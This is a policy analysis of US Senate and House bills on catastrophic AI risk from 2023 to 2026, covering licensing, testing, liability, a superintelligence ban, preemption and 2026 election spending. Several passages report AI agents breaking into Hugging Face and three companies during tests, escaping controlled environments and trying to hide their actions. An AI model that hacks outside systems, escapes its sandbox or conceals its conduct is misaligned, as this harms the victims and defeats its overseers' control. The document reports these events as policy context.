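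Hickok and Rotenberg asked Schumer in June 2023 to hold public hearings. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they argue that because he did not, neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or the need to act, and bills with support in both parties failed. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations.

Secrecy probably did less damage than Hickok and Rotenberg think. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal held public hearings on the same subject in the same year, with well-known witnesses and plenty of press, but their proposal got no further than Schumer's effort. The delay may have mattered more. Schumer could schedule votes until January 2025, but he spent the first year educating senators about AI, and the roadmap came out only six months before a presidential election. He was interested in the subject but never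 championed a particular bill on catastrophic risk.

### The licensing framework of September 2023

Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Judiciary Committee's panel on privacy and technology, and Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its senior minority member. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told them that the government should license the most powerful models. The two senators published a one-page framework that September.

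Under the framework, a company would need a licence from a new independent body to develop a sophisticated general-purpose model or AI for a high-risk use such as facial recognition. The body could audit licence holders. People harmed by AI could sue, and companies could not defend themselves with Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The two senators also wanted export controls and protections for children.

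The licensing plan would have been stricter than anything a state has enacted, but Hawley and Blumenthal did not turn it into a bill, so it had no cosponsors and no committee considered it. The one-page plan also doesn't specify what a company must show to get a licence, which is the hardest part.

Both men had clashed with technology companies before turning to AI. Blumenthal opened the May hearing by saying that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake. Hawley had investigated Google as Missouri's attorney general, and he criticised Schumer for inviting monopolists to advise the Senate in private.

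They also share a concern for child protection. In 2025 they introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering anyone under 18 AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate friendship or emotional support. Parents whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after long use of chatbots attended the committee vote, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

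At a hearing in September 2026, Hawley said he did not know whether people who expect AI to end humanity were right, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He objects to companies warning that their products may be out of control while avoiding responsibility for the damage. This gives advocates of catastrophic-risk policy some common ground with him. But his distrust of the companies also made him reject an antitrust exemption that would let them cooperate with one another, and some agreements to slow development might need one.

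### Romney's group and the bill of December 2024

Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, was worried mainly about weapons. He told a 2023 hearing that he was more terrified than hopeful about AI. In April 2024 he, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent Schumer's group a framework covering biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. They justified it as a matter of national security. Reed, a Democrat, chaired the Armed Services Committee. King, an independent who sits with the Democrats, had led a national commission on cyber defence. He and Moran, a Kansas Republican, sat on the Intelligence Committee.

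They would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or meant for work in one of the dangerous fields. The government would have intervened at three points:

- Sellers of large amounts of advanced computing hardware would report who was buying it.
- Developers would notify the government before training such a model and protect it from theft.
- Before release, developers would need a licence, which could allow anything from open publication to use by a few vetted customers.

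The senators left open whether an existing department or a new agency should do this. Their licence had a clearer test than Hawley and Blumenthal's, because officials would check only whether the developer had guarded against those four dangers. The test did not cover bias, copyright or jobs. This narrow scope made agreement easier, but it also left out loss of control, which drew the Senate's attention two years later.

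On December 19, 2024, Romney introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, with Reed, Moran, King and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, as cosponsors. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to check that developers had adequate safeguards before deployment. The title suited a Republican Senate, but the bill came too late to pass. It expired when the two-year Congress ended on January 3, 2025, the day Romney retired.

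Reed, Moran, King and Hassan all stayed in the Senate and could have reintroduced the bill, but there is no sign that any of them did. When a champion leaves, his vote is easy enough to replace, but somebody also has to make the bill a priority again every two years. Romney announced his retirement in September 2023, so his group had more than a year to find another champion.

### The 99–1 vote of July 2025

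The senators worried about AI next opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, had put it into President Trump's budget bill. The administration supported it, and OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for it, according to The 19th's *States can still pass AI regulations* (2025).

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had worked with Blumenthal on children's online safety, negotiated the moratorium down to five years, then gave up on the compromise and moved to delete the clause. Early on July 1, 2025, the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no. Cruz voted to remove his own proposal once he had lost, so the count overstates how many senators objected to the moratorium.

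The vote to delete the clause is also weak evidence of concern about catastrophic risk. The 19th describes opposition to the clause from groups as far apart as the conservative Heritage Foundation and the Rape, Abuse and Incest National Network. Some opponents wanted to protect children and others wanted to protect the powers of the states. They could all support deleting the clause without agreeing on any rule for AI companies.

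Passing a law takes a different kind of coalition, because its members have to agree on definitions, duties and penalties. This one would have split over preemption. Blackburn said that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal ones that override them, such as her children's safety bill. So she was open to preemption in exchange for the right federal law, while many of her allies in that vote opposed preemption altogether.

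The Senate's rules also make it easier to block legislation than to pass it. A budget bill needs only a simple majority, as does an amendment to remove part of it, but 41 senators can prevent a vote on ordinary legislation. The 99–1 result still helped champions in the states. Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months later, and he might have hesitated if Congress had just declared such a law unenforceable.

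### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their main bill on catastrophic risk on September 29, 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department, whose laboratories maintain the country's nuclear weapons and regularly do classified work.

Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and weights. Officials would test how likely the model was to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes loss of control, deception of the model's operators, use as a weapon by an adversary, and a significant erosion of civil liberties or healthy labour markets. A developer that released a model without taking part would pay a penalty of at least $1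 million a day, whereas SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation.

However, the bill sets no standard that a model must meet. If the tests found risks, the department would report them to the developer, who could still release the model. In that respect the bill is weaker than both the 2023 licensing plan and Wiener's SB 1047. But it would give the government far more access than any state law does. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

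The bill's most quoted line directs the energy secretary to develop options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", which only Congress could act on. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, goes beyond the text in warning that the Energy Department could take over a company's technology if it judged the danger likely enough. The article adds that few people would advance frontier AI under that threat.

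Two practical objections are stronger. Copying the weights of every frontier model to a government site would give foreign intelligence services another place to steal them from. The bill also provides no money for the testing, which would require scarce and expensive staff. A later Congress could solve both problems, perhaps addressing the first by having officials test models on the companies' own computers.

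S. 2938 would have applied to the Hugging Face break-in more clearly than California's or New York's laws. It counts a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators" as out of control even if nobody is hurt. But it sets no deadline for reporting such an event, so officials would have had to know enough to ask about it.

Blackburn became a cosponsor in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), which suggested that a subcommittee chair might have enough influence to get the bill considered. By June, Blumenthal and Blackburn were still the bill's only cosponsors, and it had no recorded action since its referral to committee, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

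### How the incidents of 2026 reached the Senate

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems, but it did not yet know who. Five days later, OpenAI said its own agent was responsible and that the company had "intentionally not enabled" some safeguards during the test. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes these events and the first bills that followed.

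In September, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and the heads of several companies called for slower development, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their bill. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they argued (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

Hawley had also opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in, and on September 30 he held a hearing on rogue agents in a Homeland Security subcommittee he chairs, which is responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. He invited Altman, who declined. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

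The hearing showed how isolated Hawley was among Republicans. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa spoke mostly about staying ahead of China, although Ashley Moody, also of Florida, asked about incident reporting. Blumenthal said companies could simply stop being "morally bound" by the accord they had signed with Trump the day before, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). The hearing ended with no agreement on what to do next.

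Hawley next introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, on about October 1. The bill would extend the main federal law against hacking to AI agents. Anyone who knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage would be liable, as would a developer who had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

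Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, had told the hearing that prosecutors may struggle to use existing hacking laws because those laws require proof of intent, a standard written for people. The new bill would ease that problem. Under it, a prosecutor could have asked whether it was reasonable for OpenAI to leave safeguards off in a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI could have answered that this is how to measure that ability.

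Liability is a good tool for damage that a company can pay for, and it needs no new agency. It works badly for the worst cases, because a company cannot compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic and faces the same threat of bankruptcy whether it causes a very large disaster or an extreme one. The Hawley–Murphy bill also covers only hacking, so it would supplement the testing bill but could not replace it.

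### Two bills that are easy to confuse

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), published by Semafor on September 10, reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within a week. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was leading talks on the bill with Cruz and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. It was separate from the bill Hawley and Blumenthal were promoting, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) treats the two efforts separately. According to aides, the Klobuchar talks built on an AI innovation and accountability bill that she and Thune had moved through committee in the previous Congress.

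| | Hawley–Blumenthal, S. 2938 | Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Hawley–Murphy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take part in federal tests | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic risks | Safeguard agents against hacking |
| Run by | Energy Department | Commerce Department | Courts and attorneys general |
| Power to stop a release | Only if the developer will not take part | Negotiators wanted one, with appeal to a federal court | None in advance, but attorneys general can sue to stop hacking offences |
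| State laws | Left in place | Overridden for certain risks | State attorneys general help to enforce it |
| Named supporters | Hawley, Blumenthal, Blackburn | Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar | Hawley, Murphy |
| December 2026 | No sign of action since referral in September 2025 | No sign of an introduced bill | Introduced, no sign of a vote |

Details of the draft come mostly from anonymous aides and a lobbyist, so they show what the negotiators were discussing, not what they had agreed. CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported the duty of care, the power to block a release and the limits on state laws. Three days later, CNA's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* added that the commerce secretary could demand evidence of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test a company's products.

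A federal duty of care with a power to stop a release would have enacted nationwide much of what Newsom vetoed in California in 2024. Its negotiators were far better placed than Hawley to pass a bill, because Thune controlled the Senate floor and Cruz the committee. That made the proposal the most likely route to a law in 2026, according to Gold (2026) in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, which also reported that the senators disagreed about how far to go.

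By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In November he hoped the next Congress could find common ground on catastrophic risk.

Preemption was one likely source of trouble. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. In a letter published by ARI (2026), consumer and AI safety groups, including the organisations behind Wiener's SB 1047, asked Senate leaders for government-set standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further.

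Their caution made sense, because Republicans had tried to override state laws the year before and offered nothing in return. But the trade in this draft might have been worthwhile. No state law lets officials stop the release of a dangerous model, and a federal power to do so would be worth more than the transparency rules some states might lose. That would have depended on whether negotiators kept the power in the bill and whether an administration that opposed regulation would ever use it.

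### Committee, floor and sixty votes

Sponsors do not choose which committee considers their bill, and S. 2938 went to the Commerce Committee, where neither Hawley nor Blumenthal sits. The chair, Cruz, had written the moratorium and was negotiating his own bill. He could let S. 2938 expire without holding a vote or giving a reason.

The GUARD Act had the same two sponsors but went to the Judiciary Committee, where both sit. The committee approved it 22–0 in April 2026. The outcome differed partly because protecting children is an easier cause, but also because the sponsors had a chance to argue for their bill and amend it in committee. The committee narrowed the rules on age checks and softened the criminal ban on chatbots' sexual conversations with minors, but raised the fine to $250,000 per offence.

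After a bill leaves committee, the majority leader still has to find floor time for it. Thune had not scheduled a vote on the GUARD Act when it left committee. In September his deputy, John Barrasso, said he did not expect any AI safety proposal to get a vote in the few weeks available, citing other priorities. Thune used two of the last votes before the election on bills about data centres' energy costs and stock trading by members of Congress.

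The data-centre bill ran into the third obstacle. The House had passed it 417–3, but in the Senate it got 57 of the 60 votes that most bills need to end debate. Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026) reports that Democrats thought the bill too weak, and also knew that passing it five weeks before the election could help its sponsor, Jon Husted of Ohio, keep his seat. Even with a better argument for a bill, a sponsor cannot easily persuade the other party to give him a success so close to an election.

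Senators can avoid the debate and the 60-vote threshold by asking for unanimous consent, but then a single objection blocks the bill. Mark Warner of Virginia tried this on September 29 with an AI safety bill he had written with two other Democrats. Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). His request was a reasonable way for Warner to get a refusal on the record, but it had almost no chance of producing a law.

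The Senate can find sixty votes when its leaders want them. On November 9 it voted 73–25 to advance a bill on energy permits that includes protections against data centres' costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). No bill on catastrophic risk has had that kind of backing, or enough public supporters to suggest it would pass. Hawley and Blumenthal had gained one cosponsor by the summer of 2026.

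Some Democrats want to bypass the existing committees. John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed handling AI in a single select committee. Cruz said that taking the subject away from his committee and others "makes no sense", and some of the incoming Democratic chairs did not immediately support the idea. Schumer, whom Democrats re-elected as their leader on December 1, had not said where he stood, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

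All of these bills expire when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Cantwell is likely to replace Cruz as chair of Commerce, and she wants enforceable federal standards and independent audits before release, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. With 56 seats, Democrats will need four Republicans to reach 60, and Hawley could be one of them. Overriding a Trump veto would take eleven Republicans and two-thirds of the House.

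## Two opposed bills of 2026: a ban on superintelligence and a national framework

The Senate bills on testing and liability assume that companies will keep building more capable models. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed to stop them from doing so. Two months earlier Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had introduced a bill that would let development continue under federal audits and override much of what the states require. Both bills address catastrophic risk, and by December neither had received a vote.

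### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders had already tried to slow the industry in March, when he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill would bar anyone from building a new data centre until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. He and Casar announced their proposed ban on superintelligence on September 3, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

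Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on September 23, and it went to the Commerce Committee. Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, and it went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, lists Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, among the original sponsors. Ro Khanna of California also cosponsored the bill, according to Crowell & Moring. The total number of cosponsors is unconfirmed.

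The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. According to Sanders' press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, it defines this as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing the federal government". An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, covering any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. Some models on sale in 2026 arguably met that threshold already.

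The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This may be the most far-reaching part of the bill because, read literally, it could outlaw models that people were already using. Three leading companies had already reported models that could give meaningful help with a biological weapon, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide what they were doing.

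Sanders and Casar also want an immediate pause on advanced AI, which they generally define as models trained with at least 10^25 operations. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a model, or deploy one that had not yet been released. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before release.

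The bill's threshold of 10^25 operations is the same as the EU's and a tenth of California's. If a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million, one of 10^25 costs $10 million. Many companies well behind the frontier can afford that, so the pause would affect far more developers than any American law does, unless the new secretary raised the threshold in one of the yearly adjustments the bill calls for.

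People who recklessly broke certain provisions could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with the prison terms for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could lose its charter and have to dissolve, a penalty the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

At the launch, the two sponsors said the ban should be a top priority if Democrats won Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Ansari has since written on X that a pause, regulation of an "out of control industry" and a ban on superintelligence should be at the top of the "Democratic agenda on day 1". She did not say which should come first if Democrats could not pass all three.

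### Obernolte's draft and the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte began with a much larger text, the Great American AI Act, which he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a draft for public comment on June 4, 2026. The 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It would also have written the federal testing centre, CAISI, into law, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

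On July 23 the two introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. Its duties increase with the size of the company:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
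- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check that it has.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire an assessor, licensed by the government, to judge at least every six months whether its precautions are adequate.

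The assessor would have to do more than any state requires. Unlike an Illinois auditor, the assessor would have to judge the safety plan itself and recommend corrections if it was weak. The bill sets no clear penalty for a company that rejects those recommendations, though it allows for regulations on when corrections are mandatory.

The bill counts any loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. It would therefore very probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, unlike the state laws.

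The commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it by making a new finding each time. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

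The FRONTIER Act's procedure would be the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. In June, President Trump had used export controls to force Anthropic's models off the market. If an administration cited imminent catastrophic risk to justify such a step, the act would require it to give written reasons and let the company challenge a final order in court.

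LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists five original cosponsors, three Democrats (Trahan, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam) and two Republicans (Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin). The bill had 11 cosponsors by mid-November. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, and neither appears to have voted on it.

| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | FRONTIER Act |
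|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any superintelligence or precursor; pause on models from 10^25 operations | Models above 10^26 operations |
| Before release | Approval from a new department | A published report, without approval |
| Power to stop a model | Permanent ban, general pause, then refusal of approval | Emergency orders against imminent catastrophic risk |
| Enforcement | Department of Artificial Intelligence | Commerce Department, US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in |
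| Highest penalties | 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company | 10 years in prison; $10 million a day |
| State laws | Sponsors' summaries mention no override | Overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Support in Congress | Sanders, Casar, Ansari and Khanna named | Obernolte and 11 cosponsors from both parties |
| Prospects | Almost none while Trump is president | Uncertain, but far better |

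### Whether a ban could work

The argument for a ban is strong if one accepts that nobody knows how to control a system more capable than people. In that case, the public could learn from an audit that a company had built something uncontrollable, but only after it existed. A law also binds every American company at once, so a company can slow down without letting its rivals overtake it. Sanders argued that it is irresponsible to let the industry's leaders build more advanced systems if they admit they are losing control. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said that catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course.

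The strongest argument that the ban is unenforceable concerns its definition of superintelligence. Like the definition in Alex Sobel's British bill, it gives developers no way to check in advance whether a model will qualify. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that an engineer had been reckless about crossing a threshold that experts could not identify.

The pause would be easier to enforce, because officials can estimate computation from the number of chips and how long they run. A run of 10^25 operations takes 10,000 chips about a month, and that many chips are hard to hide. But a thousand chips could do it in about nine and a half months, and better methods will eventually allow developers to train dangerous models below any fixed threshold. The bill would probably work well against large companies for some years and then less well, unless the department kept changing the rules.

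The other objection is that a ban would give China the lead. Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry object to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. The sponsors answer that the bill would direct the government to seek such agreements and use export controls against countries that kept building. Sanders also urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi Jinping.

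That answer works better for the ban than for the pause. A country gains nothing by being first to build a system it cannot control, but this deters its leaders only if they believe they could not control it. The pause would also stop work on models that nobody considers superintelligent, and it would start before China had agreed to anything. Its length would depend partly on the White House, because the department has to be fully staffed before the pause can end. A president who disliked the law could quickly fill the posts with people who would write weak rules.

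### Whether the framework removes more than it adds

Obernolte's bill would apply in every state, including the 47 without a frontier AI law, and would give the federal government the power to halt a model, which no state government has. Subramanyam argued for the bill on practical grounds, calling the situation a "four-alarm fire" and the bill "not perfect", but saying Congress needed one that could pass and become law (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

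Critics charge that a national framework mainly removes state protections. That charge fits the June draft better, since it could have overridden all three state laws on frontier developers along with much else. The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects, but its override has no expiry date. States could no longer enforce "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits or incident reports, which are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. A state might argue that the word "new" exempts laws already in force, but the sponsors say they want one uniform standard. States could still protect minors and enforce general laws. They might also be free to pass a duty of care like the one in Scott Wiener's vetoed SB 1047, because the three subjects do not clearly include it.

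On paper, the FRONTIER Act would give companies more duties than the state laws it would replace. The main danger is that the federal duties depend on officials who may not want to impose them. The six-monthly assessments would become compulsory only a year after the Commerce Department licensed its first assessor, so the department could block them by never licensing one. States would have no power to fill the gap. The bill would also override state laws as soon as it became law, but the duty to publish a safety plan would begin a year later. During that year, large developers might have no legal duty to publish a plan anywhere in the United States.

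State attorneys general could sue under the federal law, a partial safeguard, but they could not make the department write rules or license assessors. Congress could largely remove the problem by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement took effect.

The bill's standard for adequate precautions is also open to dispute. An assessor has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a million deaths has an expected toll of 1,000 lives, but it may pass if the developer can plausibly claim that its medical uses will save 2,000. Many people would refuse that trade, and companies are well placed to produce optimistic estimates of what their products will do.

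The Commerce Department may raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, Congress will have to pass another law to cover them.

### Whether the bolder bill helps the moderate one

An extreme proposal can make a moderate one look like a reasonable compromise. It can also draw supporters away from the moderate one, or lead opponents to treat any regulation as a first step toward a ban. Sociologists call these radical flank effects and have found examples of them both helping and hurting moderate proposals. There is very little evidence yet for AI.

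Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" for pushing Congress to act, but that "a more measured approach is necessary". His response could mean that the ban was making other proposals look moderate, or equally that he worried about being associated with it. He did not say whether the ban had made his own work easier or harder.

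Cosponsorship is a slightly better clue. The FRONTIER Act still had its original five cosponsors in early September and 11 by mid-November, so all the growth came after Sanders announced the ban. But in the same period an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly, OpenAI disclosed more incidents, and the country held an election. Ten House members from both parties cited agents that had escaped from controlled environments when they asked their leaders that September to speed up pending AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Those incidents explain the new cosponsors at least as well as the ban does.

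Nor did the ban visibly help the moderate talks in the Senate, which stalled within a week of its introduction.

Some evidence suggests that the ban is pulling Democrats toward stricter proposals. Khanna plans a bill that would forbid models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for company employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has published a framework that builds on the Sanders–Casar bill. In a Democratic Congress, these proposals could take attention and floor time from the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors could also present the act to Republicans as the alternative to these stricter proposals.

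Supporters of regulation were split before Sanders announced his ban. Three months earlier, in June, Mollenkamp reported that Trahan had met significant pushback over preemption. None of the ban's four named backers was an original sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, but none has publicly said they would vote against it. If Democrats bring a framework to the House floor in 2027, members of Casar's caucus will have to decide whether it is worth giving up the state laws. They would face that choice even if nobody had proposed a ban.

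## What the 2026 congressional elections did to supporters and opponents of AI regulation

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, so from January they will decide which AI bills get a hearing. Two rival donor networks had spent more than $115 million, most of it on congressional races, but this spending explains little of the result. Voters cared most about the economy, and when campaigns discussed AI, they usually talked about data centres.

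### The two networks and their money

Leading the Future, the network that opposed Alex Bores, wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network started in August 2025 and that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the same amount.

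Public First wants stricter oversight of AI companies. It works through a non-profit, Public First Action, which has ties to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that the non-profit had raised $80 million by the end of September, half of it from Anthropic. NDTV Profit also names Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, among the network's funders.

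| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One light federal rulebook in place of state laws | Stronger safeguards and more government oversight |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic |
| Spent on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 or 42 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

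Both networks have a financial interest in the outcome. Investors in AI companies gain from light regulation, and Anthropic could gain if the law required its rivals to take the precautions it already takes. Elon Musk outspent both networks, putting more than $445 million into the year's elections, and the crypto industry's Fairshake spent $166 million.

The totals are approximate. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker cited by Stan, counted only $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, but the networks' own totals probably include state races and running costs. Some of the money is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by the Intercept, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

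### Advertisements that left out AI

Leading the Future copied the crypto industry's successful 2024 method of talking about whatever moved voters in a given district. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported in February that the super PAC's advertisements would cover subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, even if they never mentioned AI. Public First did much the same. Curi's *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (2026) reported that both networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI.

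Advertising on issues such as immigration is a sensible way to win a race, but it means that a victory is almost no evidence of what voters think of AI regulation. A candidate who benefits from these advertisements also hasn't promised anyone anything about AI, and so remains free to take any position on it.

Guardrails Alliance, the smaller group that some OpenAI employees helped fund, took the opposite approach and attacked candidates over their positions on AI. It spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican whom Leading the Future supported. Both lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Two races in a year of large swings are too few to show the attacks worked.

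### Why the win rates say little

By NDTV Profit's count of November 7, 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, and two races were still uncalled. In one of those, the Mississippi Senate race, the group's candidate, Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith, then lost to the Democrat Scott Colom, according to CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset*. The result of the other is unconfirmed, so the final number of winners is 41 or 42.

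That is a success rate of at least 85%, against 59% for Public First, but both networks could have produced these records without influencing any races. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. It should expect 42 winners even if its money changes no votes. A group that backs three candidates with a 95% chance and 14 with a 50% chance should expect about ten.

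The numbers in the example are invented, but Leading the Future did back many candidates in safe seats. In Louisiana, for instance, it supported Julia Letlow. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* described her as the favourite for both the Republican nomination and the Senate seat. Bot Mutiny reports that by late October AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

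Money spent on a safe seat can still be useful to the donor. Where one party always wins, the primary decides who takes the seat, and a little-known candidate may remember who helped early. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries, including the $8 million against Bores, and only about $10 million on the general election. But the group cannot fairly count every safe winner as proof of its power. A fairer test would compare its candidates' vote shares with those of similar candidates who got no help.

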